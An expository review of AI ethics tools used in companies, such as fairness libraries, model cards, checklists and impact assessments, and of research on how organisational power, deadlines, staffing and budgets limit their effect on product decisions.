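# AI ethics tools inside companies: organisational constraints and evidence of effect

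## AI ethics tools and the companies that use them

An AI ethics tool is a resource that helps people find, assess or reduce ethical problems while they build or deploy an AI system. It may be software, a form, a checklist or instructions for running a meeting. Large technology companies began publishing these tools around 2018, and universities, charities and public bodies have added many more. The tools address problems such as systems that work worse for some groups of people than for others, systems that expose private data, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain to the people affected, such as rejected loan applicants. The industry usually calls this work responsible AI. Researchers call anyone who builds, designs, manages or reviews AI systems as part of a job a practitioner.

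A toolkit is a packaged set of such tools, with instructions, for use in many organisations. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, define toolkits as "curated collections of tools and materials". They searched the web in 2021 much as a practitioner would, found 57 candidates and studied 27 of them closely. Not all of the 27 were called toolkits, so the distinction between a tool and a toolkit is loose in practice.

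*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) places AI ethics tools between ethical principles, which are too abstract to apply directly, and mathematical definitions, which take considerable expertise to use. For example, a bank's published principles might include fairness, but an engineer can't calculate fairness from the principle alone. The engineer needs a metric such as the demographic parity difference, which is the highest approval rate in any group minus the lowest. A model that approves 60% of men and 45% of women scores 0.15. The bank must still decide which groups to compare, whether equal approval rates are the right goal, and how large a gap to accept. A tool packages the calculation, or a set of questions about it, so that people without research training can apply it to a real product.

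### Five kinds of tool

Fairlearn, a free Python library, is an example of fairness software. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions, and a label for each person's group, such as sex or age band. The library splits the data by group and returns a table of measures such as error rates, with the differences or ratios between groups. It can also plot several candidate models on one chart, with performance on one axis and fairness on the other. Fairlearn also offers algorithms to reduce any gap the user finds. Some transform the data before training, some train the model under a fairness constraint, and some leave the model unchanged and set a separate decision threshold for each group. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), who maintain the project, warn in *Fairlearn* that nobody can guarantee fairness this way, and that an assessment may sometimes mean arguing against deployment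 altogether.

Documentation tools produce a record for other people to read. The best known is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed as a one- to two-page document that developers publish alongside a trained model. Its nine sections cover:

- model details
- intended use, including uses the developers consider out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups and conditions across which performance may vary
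- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations such as age and sex
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The intended readers include companies deciding whether to adopt the model, policymakers, and people affected by its output. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original guidance for the format predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which applied a monitoring tool to 5,816 models, reports systematic gaps in how developers publish their evaluation results.

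Deon, a tool from the data-science organisation DrivenData, adds an ethics checklist to a project folder. A data scientist types one command to create a file called ETHICS.md, which contains 21 questions covering data collection through to deployment. They include whether the team has tested for different error rates across groups and whether it can switch the model off once it is in use. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* recommends creating the file as the first step of a project and encourages teams to delete items that do not apply. The items are meant to prompt discussion, and DrivenData deliberately does not recommend specific actions. The team ends up with a file of answers and any notes it chooses to keep, but the software does not check that a discussion took place.

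Some AI ethics tools are guides for team discussions. In *Consequence Scanning*, a workshop guide from the British think tank Doteveryone, a product team answers three questions: what the product's intended and unintended consequences are, which good ones to focus on, and which bad ones to mitigate. Under the session plan, *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, participants first write down consequences in silence and group similar ones. They sort these into consequences the team can act on, can influence, or can only monitor, then vote on priorities and assign responsibilities. The team adds the resulting log to its backlog of future work. The software company Salesforce uses the method, according to its own training page, *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*.

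An impact assessment takes longer and produces more documentation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) starts with a description of the system. For each intended use, the team then lists the stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms to each. It describes predictable failures and misuse, and answers yes or no to three "Sensitive Use" triggers: effects on a person's legal position or life opportunities, risk of physical or psychological injury, and threats to human rights. A final table pairs each harm with an initial idea for reducing it. The team finishes with a signed record and a list of company requirements it must meet during development.

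### From proposal to release

Companies divide the work in different ways, but a hypothetical example can show a common sequence. Suppose a software company plans a system that ranks job applicants for employers. A product manager proposes it and sets out who will use it, what it has to do and by when. Executives decide whether to fund it, how many people to assign, and what sales or growth to expect from it.

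Doteveryone recommends holding a Consequence Scanning session when a team first conceives a product, and again during roadmap planning and feature creation. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard requires an impact assessment early on, typically while the team defines the product's vision and requirements. The applicant-ranking system would meet the first Sensitive Use trigger because it affects access to employment.

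Lawyers decide how the company should interpret employment, privacy and discrimination law, which affects what engineers can do months later. Mitchell and colleagues wanted legal and privacy experts to help decide which group characteristics a developer may responsibly infer. If the lawyers advise against holding data on applicants' race, the engineers have no race labels and cannot use Fairlearn to compare error rates by race.

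Engineers choose the data, the type of model and the measure of success. They would run Deon when they create the project folder and use most of Fairlearn once a trained model produces predictions. The ethics team, the staff whose formal job is responsible AI, typically chooses the company's templates, trains the product team and comments on its assessments. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes well-resourced companies that published principles and then created such teams to put them into practice. These teams use educational and documentation tools to explain ideas such as fairness to colleagues who build products.

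As release approaches, the engineers complete the model card and the product manager updates the impact assessment. Some companies also have a launch gate, a review that a product must pass before release. Someone with decision authority, the formal power to change, delay or stop a product, then decides whether to release it. This is often an executive or a senior product manager. The tools record little about the decision. Microsoft's sign-off table has space for the reviewer's name and role, confirmation that people with different expertise contributed, a date and comments. It has no separate field for approval or refusal, and the template lets each part of the organisation decide which approvals are needed.

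Survey evidence is consistent with this for some of the roles. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. Managers tended to set guidelines and arrange training, and often led impact assessments with requirements analysts, who specify what a system has to do. Developers checked model outputs and looked for more representative training data. Testers compared performance across populations, while security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control. The respondents came from a paid survey platform and online forums and described their own habits, so the survey is better evidence of what people in each role see as their responsibility than of what they do.

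### The gap between principles and practice

Companies' AI ethics tools multiplied because so many ethical principles for AI had already been published. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, counted more than 70 documents recommending such principles, all from the previous three years. The documents largely agreed with one another, and in May 2019, 42 governments endorsed a common set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. This agreement did little to help the engineers who had to build AI. *From What to How* cites a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions, and calls for a second phase of AI ethics that would turn principles into practice.

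Why had companies not made that translation themselves? Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, offer five explanations:

- AI's harms are broad and often come from many systems acting together, while engineers tend to look at one product.
- Responsibility falls between many hands. Engineers answer for quality and managers for revenue, and each may expect someone else to handle social harm. Ethicists may sit in an advisory role without real say.
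- Engineers and social scientists frame the problems differently. An engineer may reduce justice to a formula, and a social scientist may propose reforms that no engineer could carry out.
- There are already too many tools, often with poor instructions. Morley's group had catalogued 106 tools and methods, and researchers had arguably not tested them enough to say which work best and where.
- Organisational processes and norms get in the way.

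A later paper by the same group adds misaligned incentives, according to Abhishek Gupta's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021).

Schiff and colleagues cite a harsher argument, that companies push responsibility onto designers and experts to keep scrutiny away from business decisions. They grant that this may be true of some firms, but prefer a more charitable view of companies as competing coalitions, some of them sincere. The disagreement matters because every AI ethics tool relies on a theory of change, an assumed chain of steps from using the tool to a better product. A practitioner uses the tool, notices a problem and proposes a fix, which someone with the authority to decide then accepts. If companies mainly lack know-how, good tools should close much of the gap. If the trouble is that nobody owns the problem, or that its owner gains by ignoring it, no one will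 accept the fix, however good the tool is. Most of Schiff and colleagues' explanations concern the organisation at least as much as the individual's knowledge.

By 2021, Morley's group had grown doubtful of the tools for translating principles into practice. In *Ethics as a service*, it judged almost all of them either too flexible or too strict. A tool that is too flexible lets a company claim ethical credit for doing very little, and one that is too strict ignores the setting in which people use the product. The group still thought the tools necessary.

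### How far use has grown

Companies adopted the tools anyway. The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners in industry. The team started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer-science and other databases, and followed citations until no new papers turned up. The search ended in August 2025. Two team members annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the findings into themes.

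The review describes a clear change after 2022. In earlier studies, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Teams found bias by chance or after public complaints, and researchers often had to introduce participants to tools they had never heard of. From 2023 on, more participants described established procedures for fairness testing and said they already used toolkits such as Fairlearn, sometimes in adapted form. Specialist roles appeared, including responsible AI engineer and policy analyst. At some companies, good documentation counted towards practitioners' performance targets.

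Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the evidence for the trend comes from comparing later studies with earlier ones that questioned different people. As companies create specialist posts, researchers also find more specialists to interview, and that alone would make later participants sound better informed. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The growth is very likely real, because so many separate teams report it, but its size is unknown.

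The evidence is also heavily Western. Deng and colleagues count 130 studies with participants from the United States and only nine with participants from Asia. (Elsewhere in the review the American share is 38%, which does not match, but neither figure helps with Asia.)

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that meet its criteria, so the review partly summarises their own work. Microsoft also started Fairlearn, although the project has governed itself independently since 2021. The field is small, and people who build the tools often study them as well. Michael Madaio, for example, co-wrote the Fairlearn paper, the study of 27 toolkits and the scoping study of evaluations. Such ties give researchers access that outsiders rarely get, but they are also a reason to read the favourable findings with some care. The review also includes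 unfavourable findings, reporting that more than 120 of the studies describe responsible AI work as a low priority for companies.

A larger limit is that most of the studies deal with predictive systems, such as those that score loans or rank applicants. Deng and colleagues call generative AI substantially under-studied. They also ask for research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different habits. Findings about fairness software may not carry over to generative AI. Fairlearn, for example, compares predictions with true outcomes, but a chatbot's open-ended answer often has no single true outcome.

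Even for predictive systems, adoption figures don't show how often the tools changed what a company decided to release. An engineer can run Fairlearn, find a gap between groups, and file the results while the release goes ahead on schedule. A study of adoption counts that engineer as a user, along with a colleague whose results persuaded a manager to hold the product back.

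## What ethics resources say about the workplace

Whether an engineer's fairness results hold a product back depends on who sees them, what that person is paid to achieve, and how long remains before release. Earlier studies, including one led by Madaio, found that practitioners felt pressure to ship quickly and that companies lacked clear accountability for ethical problems. Wong and colleagues read AI ethics toolkits to see how far their designers had taken such conditions into account. Their paper's title adapts *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott's book about how governments simplify local life to administer it, and they argue that toolkits simplify workplaces in a similar way. A toolkit has to be usable anywhere, so its designers leave out most of what is particular to any one company.

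### How the study worked

In May and June 2021 the researchers followed references in recent papers and ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "values design toolkit". They dropped 30 of the 57 candidates they found. Nine were for non-AI systems or classroom use. Eleven offered only information or professional education, or were services that disclosed too little to study, such as those behind paywalls. Nine showed little sign of use or were mainly academic papers, and one was not in English.

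The researchers could not verify how widely practitioners had adopted any of the toolkits. They relied on indirect signs, such as mentions in practitioners' own lists, search rankings and activity around open-source code. The one author employed in industry also contributed knowledge of company teams. The researchers were less likely to keep a toolkit that largely duplicated another. They wanted a varied set and did not try to make it representative.

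Technology companies helped create 16 of the 27 toolkits, and seven list Microsoft or a Microsoft researcher among their creators. Most toolkits addressed technical staff such as developers and data scientists. The researchers recorded managers as an intended audience for two toolkits and executive leadership for one.

The three researchers asked how each toolkit described values and ethics, and how it portrayed the AI system's users and other stakeholders. They also asked what work a person would have to do to follow the guidance, and how the toolkit treated that person's organisation. Each researcher read nine toolkits and copied relevant passages onto sticky notes on a shared online whiteboard, and then all three sorted the notes into themes. This method is common in such research, but most findings are given as "many" or "few" toolkits, so a reader can't tell whether a pattern appears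 in 15 of the 27 or in 25. The researchers also acknowledge that they knew from earlier work of gaps between corporate talk and practice, and that this led them to look for more.

### How toolkit designers justify the work

Toolkit designers gave different reasons for caring about ethics, and each suits a different audience inside a company. Fairlearn's documentation defines unfairness by the harm it does to people. A university centre, the city of San Francisco and others wrote the Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit for governments and presented it as a risk management framework, in which much of the risk falls on the organisation using the system. The technology company integrate.ai wrote about "showing business leaders why fairness and transparency are good for business".

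Wong and colleagues think the language of business risk can be tactically useful, because it may give a team access to existing money and procedures, such as those for managing legal liability. They also think it is dangerous, because ethical aims may end up serving commercial ones. For example, if the hypothetical applicant-ranking system wrongly ranks down people who never learn why they got no interview, the company may face no lawsuit and lose no customers. A team that had justified its ethics work entirely as protection for the company would then have little basis for objecting to the harm to those applicants.

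Almost none of the toolkits explicitly discuss moral philosophy. Their designers appealed to human rights, "responsible innovation" or law. Audit-AI, from the hiring-software company pymetrics, takes its definition of bias and its threshold for statistical significance from the practice of the US employment regulator. An engineer can probably argue more persuasively in a meeting by citing a regulator's threshold than by citing only a principle. But because the threshold comes from US employment law, it may be the wrong test for a loan or for a hiring system in another country.

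### Who acts, and how change is supposed to follow

The toolkits give their most exact instructions for technical work, such as running a statistical test, checking unusual cases or tracking a measure, and vaguer ones for work that involves other people. Many toolkits recommend bringing in colleagues from other disciplines, executives, or people the product will affect, but Wong and colleagues found none that fully explains how. In Harms Modeling, an exercise published by Microsoft, the ideal session includes developers, designers and "business decision-makers". The researchers found little guidance on the office politics of such a meeting, where a junior developer may have to contradict the person who approved the project. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit recommends "power-aware" community engagement but offers no method for it.

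These instructions rest on several theories of change. In the simplest, an individual reflects and then acts. DrivenData describes Deon, its checklist, as a set of reminders for "developers that have influence over how data science gets done". A reminder is meant to help a developer notice a problem and then use that influence to fix it. Wong and colleagues doubt that data scientists generally have that influence.

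Other designers expect change to come from team conversation. IDEO's *AI & Ethics* (2019) is a design firm's free deck of cards, with four principles and ten activities for teams building products that rely on data. One card reads, "There is a good chance someone else is having similar thoughts". That may well be true, but it is less useful to someone whose colleagues have thought about the matter and disagree. The researchers point out that a person in that position may feel pressure to keep quiet. The deck also includes a flag for halting work on a feature that does not feel human-centred, and IDEO says all team members "should be empowered to trust their instincts and raise this Pause ...". Unless the product manager has agreed beforehand to stop when the flag goes up, a designer who raises it has only registered an opinion.

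The guide from integrate.ai recommends that business goals and ethics checks together guide technical choices, and that "executives should set the right incentives and arbitrate stalemates". Wong and colleagues quote this as an example of ethics work designed not to disturb corporate priorities. That reading is fair, but the passage is unusual among those they quote because it acknowledges that teams reach stalemates and that somebody senior has to settle them. According to the OECD's catalogue entry on the guide, *Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise*, it breaks ethics into the small decisions a team makes while building a system, so that reviews begin before the system is finished. The guide gives executives practical advice, but it offers engineers none for when their executives have set the wrong incentives.

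A few ethics resources are designed for people outside the company. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and its partners, gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and technology vendors. It is meant to work even if no employee has influence inside the company.

Wong and colleagues find that much of the collection reflects what they call solutionism, the belief that the right tool or process will solve an ethical problem. Some designers add warnings. IBM, for example, concedes in the documentation for its AI Fairness 360 software that the metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness. Even so, the proposed remedy is usually another activity within the existing development process, and rarely a change to the business model.

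### The Design Ethically kit

One of the 27 toolkits contained resources to support workplace organising. Zhou presented it in a conference talk, *Design Ethically*, along with lessons from piloting it with product teams at IBM, where she worked as a product designer. Much of the kit resembles other toolkits. It includes exercises of 30 minutes to an hour for forecasting a product's effects, and one in which a team writes its own ethical oath. Zhou, like IDEO, advises that everyone in a brainstorming session be "empowered to speak". But the kit also lists a one-hour session for a large group that introduces organising within a company.

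DrivenData writes for developers who already have influence, whereas Zhou's kit introduces organising to people who need to acquire some. Zhou's kit is also the only one in the collection that Wong and colleagues attribute to an individual tech worker, which may explain the difference. A technology company has an obvious reason not to publish instructions for organising its own staff, but Wong and colleagues did not interview toolkit designers, so this explanation is a guess. Boag et al. (2022) describe three successful campaigns by tech workers, which show that organising can work. The campaigns were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often it does.

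The kit anticipates the most distinctive of the paper's three recommendations, that designers treat AI ethics as a problem for collective action. A toolkit could help workers ask management for time and money, work out who holds power in their organisation, and contact practitioners elsewhere. It could also cover unions and walkouts. The researchers draw on Susan Silbey's work on industrial safety, in which companies too often made individual workers, typically those with the least power, responsible for avoiding catastrophe.

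The other two recommendations are milder. One is for toolkit designers to support non-technical work, for instance with methods for identifying everyone a system will affect. The other is for them to help practitioners work with people who lack technical training, for example by presenting fairness measures in a form those people can understand and question.

### From missing advice to unchanged decisions

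Wong and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it has roughly four steps:

1. Hierarchy and incentives shape decisions about products.
2. Toolkit designers write for a worker who is free to act on what the toolkit reveals.
3. They give that worker little help with managers, budgets or colleagues who disagree.
4. Toolkits are therefore unlikely to change decisions on their own.

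The claim about hierarchy and incentives is hard to dispute. One practitioner quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." But the claim applies more to some decisions than to others. Postponing a launch costs money and needs senior approval, while removing a badly mislabelled batch of training data may take an afternoon and need nobody's permission. An AI ethics tool could improve a product through many small choices of this kind without the engineer needing any more authority.

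The claim that designers imagine a worker who is free to act is weaker, partly because the researchers left out a second passage about influence in Deon's documentation. In it, DrivenData writes that deciding what is ethical is not a job for data scientists alone. Packt Hub quoted the passage when Deon was new, so it was public well before the 2021 search. The passage makes DrivenData look less naive, since it shows the organisation knew that developers do not decide alone. But DrivenData still gave developers nothing to use when the other people involved are unhelpful.

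Leaving out the question of whether workers are free is also different from assuming that they are. The collection includes Lime, open-source software that explains individual predictions from a model. Its manual has no more reason to discuss the user's manager than a spreadsheet's manual does. Wong and colleagues would probably answer that the omission itself has effects, because people may come to see whatever a toolkit leaves out as outside ethics. That is plausible, but their study does not test it.

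The study's best-supported claim is that toolkits offer little help with power. Three people read the toolkits, which is the right way to find out what they omit. Only one of the 27 had material on organising, and that is a clear result even without counts for everything else.

Wong and colleagues "start from the basis that simply creating toolkits will not be sufficient", which they take from earlier research on how companies adopt such tools. The last step of their argument is therefore partly a premise, and the 27 texts can make it more believable but can't establish it. To show that the missing advice matters, researchers would have to compare what similar teams release with and without organisational support.

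The texts also cannot show how people use them, which could make a toolkit more or less powerful than it looks on the page. If the manager of the applicant-ranking team runs the IDEO session and has the authority to delay the release, the pause flag works, although nothing on the card gave her that authority. In another company, a team might download Zhou's kit for the forecasting exercises and never open the material on organising. Practitioners also adapt toolkits, skip parts of them and combine them with whatever their employer already requires.

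### A sample from 2021

The sample of twenty-seven toolkits is small, and the researchers say that different search terms might have produced a different list. Some resources outside the sample cover the workplace in more depth. Artefact's *Advocating Responsible Tech* introduces the Ethical Explorer Pack, which the design firm made with Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. Artefact begins by acknowledging that raising ethics inside an organisation can feel like "an uphill battle", and promises to help people advocate for change whatever their role. Mozilla Foundation's *With Great Tech Comes Great Responsibility* has readers study a timeline of tech worker organising before it suggests what they might do. These examples weaken any claim that nobody writes about power, but they do less to weaken the narrower finding about what a practitioner searching for an AI ethics toolkit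 in 2021 was likely to find.

Deon, one of the toolkits in the sample, has changed very little since then. Its page still includes the sentence about developers who "have influence" and the statement that data scientists do not decide alone. Several of the page's other explanatory points match almost word for word the copy in Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* (2018). The current checklist mentions the organisation in places. For one item, teams check whether they have "discussed with our organization a plan for response" if the results harm users. Elsewhere, DrivenData writes that the conversations should be part of a larger organisational commitment to doing right.

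DrivenData also mentions "pressing deadlines and a demand to multitask". It treats deadlines as a cause of forgetting, for which a checklist is a sensible remedy. But some people remember an ethical problem and carry on because the release date is fixed, and a reminder won't help them.

IDEO still offers the cards, which it announced in May 2019. Sampson and Chapman (2019), in *AI Needs an Ethical Compass. This Tool Can Help*, trace them to a project for a medical-liability insurer. The team hoped to improve patient safety by learning from past incidents. While talking in a bar, a design researcher, a business designer and a data scientist began to worry that their work might raise doctors' premiums or lead doctors to stop reporting incidents. That conversation eventually led to the cards. Sampson and Chapman describe the card activities as "meant to provoke thought", but do not report whether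 the insurer's project changed. A design firm advises a client, and the client usually makes the decisions, so the cards come from a setting where those with doubts would not be the ones deciding.

Fairlearn changed more. Wong and colleagues note that after they finished their analysis, the project added guidance on whether a measure captures the intended concept and on the mistakes people make when they ignore a system's social setting. This answers part of their criticism, but the guidance covers the setting where the product will operate, not the engineer's own workplace.

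### Portable tools and company procedures

A more basic objection is that toolkits have to be general. A designer writing for thousands of companies cannot know who approves releases at each one, and a checklist that named one firm's committees would be useless elsewhere. Wong and colleagues accept that general toolkits are easier to share, but criticise them for leaving users to work out how the advice applies to their own company, a difficult job for which they may have no training.

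Designers of ethics toolkits can't answer organisational questions for every company, but they can include the questions, so the need for portability only partly excuses leaving them out. In the *Ideation Worksheet*, part of a playbook for product teams from Canada's Vector Institute, a team lists the subject experts who can commit to the whole development process before it builds anything. Any company could fill this in, and a manager could see from a blank entry that the team may lack such experts. A toolkit could also include questions about who has the authority to delay the release and whether that person has agreed to read the results.

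The strongest objection, to my mind's eye of a skeptical manager, would be that other procedures fill the gap.

A manager would point out that a model card need not name the person who approves a release if the company's launch gate already does. At Microsoft, for example, a team that runs Harms Modeling also works under the company's internal standard and its impact assessment. Wong and colleagues read each toolkit on its own, so they could not see the company procedures used alongside it. But a small firm that downloads Harms Modeling gets none of Microsoft's procedures. What a toolkit leaves out therefore probably matters most in companies that have no other procedures.

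### Frameworks for whole organisations

Some resources address the organisation itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect, and measuring means testing it. Governing covers the policies, people and culture that the other three functions depend on.

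NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks Govern into six categories and 19 more specific outcomes. Several concern matters that the toolkits mostly leave alone:

- Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.
- The organisation documents roles and lines of communication, and makes them clear to individuals and teams.
- Staff and partners receive training in managing AI risk.
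- The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and resources this work according to its risk priorities.
- Policies encourage critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset".

NIST says the appropriate people should be "empowered, responsible, and trained". IDEO also uses the word "empowered", but NIST addresses the organisation, which can grant that power. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-2.3*, a third-party guide to NIST's outcome on executives, adds that senior leaders should affirm how much AI risk the organisation is willing to take. Outside Govern, NIST expects the mapping work to inform an initial "go/no-go decision". It also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. Both provisions give someone other than the developer a reason to look at the results.

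The NIST framework describes outcomes and lets each organisation choose among them. None of the 19 Govern outcomes mentions release deadlines, pay, promotion, or protection for an employee who objects. An executive can formally accept responsibility for a risk and still keep the sales target that encourages taking it.

The text is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. One Govern category is explicitly about workforce diversity, so it seems likely to change. That category also includes an outcome on who oversees AI systems, which has little to do with diversity and could be kept elsewhere in the text.

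ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Schlenoff, a standards official at an engineering society, dates it to December 2023, and the software vendor Alation (2026) describes it as certifiable, meaning that a company can have an auditor check its compliance. Its clauses on leadership and support require top management to provide the necessary resources and to assign responsibilities and authority. Its annex of controls also includes a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system, which addresses the position of a worker who disagrees more directly than anything in NIST's Govern list. Certification covers the management system, so a certified company can still make a poor decision about a particular product.

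A maturity model grades an organisation on several dimensions, from ad hoc practice to established routine. Krijger and colleagues' 2022 AI ethics maturity model has six: awareness and culture, policy, governance, communication and training, development processes, and tooling. A company with excellent fairness software but no one responsible for ethics could score well on tooling but badly on governance. Guides for senior managers have a similar emphasis. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Handbook* (2025) has a chapter on measuring an organisation's maturity and another on the accountability of its top executives. ISACA's *Responsible AI From Emerging Technology to Executive Governance Imperative* promotes playbooks that give boards a shared vocabulary for AI strategy and governance maturity.

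These resources have the opposite weakness to the one Wong and colleagues found. They assign duties to leaders but give little practical help to an engineer with a worrying result. A company could reasonably use both kinds, with the organisational framework specifying who must respond to the AI ethics tool's findings.

### Starting from the obstacles

NIST and ISO start from what a well-run organisation should have, whereas *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the obstacles. Between June and September 2024, the researchers interviewed 11 people in Switzerland, nine in jobs related to responsible AI and two academics who advise companies. That September they also held a workshop in Zurich with 13 participants, nine from six companies and four from universities. They identified five groups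 of obstacles from the transcripts.

They then placed each group on a two-axis chart they call the Control-Tangibility Framework. Control is how much an organisation can influence an obstacle quickly and without depending on outsiders. Tangibility is how directly people can observe an obstacle, whether in figures or in documents such as job descriptions.

| Obstacles | What interviewees described | Organisation's control | Tangibility |
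|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | No dedicated budget; underestimated costs and time; lost profits | Second highest | Highest |
| Structural and procedural | Unclear ownership; weak support from top management; no process for conflicts with business goals | Highest | Intermediate |
| Conceptual and technical | Uncertainty about what principles mean in daily work; difficulty finding metrics | Moderate | Second lowest |
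| Cultural and behavioural | Waiting to see what other companies do | Moderate | Lowest |
| Regulatory and compliance | Vague EU rules; uncertainty about future Swiss law | Lowest | Moderate |

Interviewees raised economic obstacles most often. One imagined being a business manager determined to see a project through and said, "I might consider ways to circumvent such checks". Another thought that responsible AI would not last without a decision from the top. These remarks, from people who work on the problem inside or alongside companies, support the claim that hierarchy and incentives shape decisions.

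The chart is meant to help a company plan. Obstacles high on both axes offer early successes, and Viganò and colleagues argue that making the less tangible ones visible stops managers from neglecting them. But a manager who needs to show progress could use the chart to do the opposite, approving the budget line and the new job title while postponing work on the culture. They anticipate this objection and argue that partial efforts are unlikely to satisfy regulators or sustain the business. They test neither that claim nor whether using the chart changes what a company does.

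The study is a small pilot, and its authors warn against generalising beyond Switzerland. Four of the interviewees' eight employers were consultancies or sold AI compliance services, so some participants had a commercial interest in the problem. Companies in the innovation programme behind the project helped to fund it. The researchers placed each obstacle on the chart by discussing it among themselves, and they expect the positions to differ between companies.

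The control axis measures what the organisation can change, so an employee's chart would look very different. Structural obstacles rank as the most controllable because a company can reassign roles and rewrite its procedures, which a data scientist usually can't do. For employees who need support from above, Viganò and colleagues suggest presenting ethical issues as questions of risk or competitive advantage, and finding allies in the legal and compliance departments. Wong and colleagues considered this kind of business language both useful and risky. Viganò and colleagues also propose a dedicated budget, project plans that count the cost of ethics work, and credit for that work in promotion decisions. These measures would strengthen an employee's position, but management would have to introduce them.

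## Deadlines, staffing and money

Viganò and colleagues count both missing budgets and underestimated time as economic obstacles. Other researchers use the term "resource constraints" and include staffing. But a company can be short of time, skilled staff or money without being short of the other two, and each shortage hinders a different kind of AI ethics tool.

### What each shortage prevents

A team with few weeks left before release will struggle most with workshops and impact assessments, which need several busy people to meet early enough for their answers to affect the design. A model card is easier to complete because an engineer can fill one in during the last week, although by then it may only describe a problem that nobody has time to fix.

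Skills matter most for fairness software. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how the basic measures differ. Disparate impact, for example, compares how often a model recommends people from each group, while equal opportunity compares how often it recommends the qualified people in each group. A hiring model that recommends 40% of men and 40% of women does well on the first measure, but it could still do badly on the second by recommending 80% of the qualified men and only 60% of the qualified women.

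In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners ran all the measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to defend the model as fair. In another, from 2022, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which leaves in other data that reveals a person's sex. An extra month before release would not have helped these people much without training.

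Even companies with the right skills may have few people to test for fairness, because they often assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first. Many companies also have too few designers, user researchers and policy staff working on responsible AI, so practitioners take on work outside their roles, which Deng and colleagues link to burnout. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated posts, but responsible AI still has far fewer staff than the rest of AI development.

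Money matters most for tools that depend on outsiders, such as specialists in medicine or the people a system will affect. Participants in two of the reviewed studies, from 2024 and 2025, described failed attempts to involve outside experts in evaluating a model. Their responsible AI teams had too little budget to recruit the experts, and the experts' timelines did not match the teams'. A larger budget would not necessarily have solved the timeline problem.

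### A checklist designed with practitioners

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) provide early evidence of how release schedules affect AI fairness work in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. They recruited 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including 15 product or program managers and 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers. They began with 14 interviews, in which they showed participants a surgical checklist as an example. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a fairness checklist based on existing checklists and earlier research.

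In 27 workshops, 38 of the practitioners then marked up the draft checklist. They put sticky notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. The researchers revised the checklist after each of two rounds. In the second, they also showed participants storyboards of how a team might use it, some hopeful and some not.

Participants described companies that rewarded speed. One software engineer said, "Our competitors are on a weekly cadence." Schedules usually had no set point for discussing fairness, so anyone who raised it had to interrupt other work. A data scientist explained, "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something." Colleagues could then see that person as the cause of a delay, and some participants held back because they feared for their careers.

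Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, mainly because it would give fairness an official place in the schedule. A product manager said that when a team has too much to do, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Participants wanted items that matched the stages of their existing work, and identified moments when their teams already paused and could go through a few. They asked for examples, templates and the freedom to adapt the items to their own product. One designer wanted everybody to have a "big red button" for stopping a release without getting a reputation as a troublemaker.

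The first draft covered six stages with six to fourteen items each, so it had at least 36 items, compared with Deon's 21. Most participants thought it would be hard to consult the people a system affects, often for lack of resources. Several expected trouble monitoring fairness after launch, when their teams tracked revenue, speed and user adoption but not fairness, even where they had tested for it before release.

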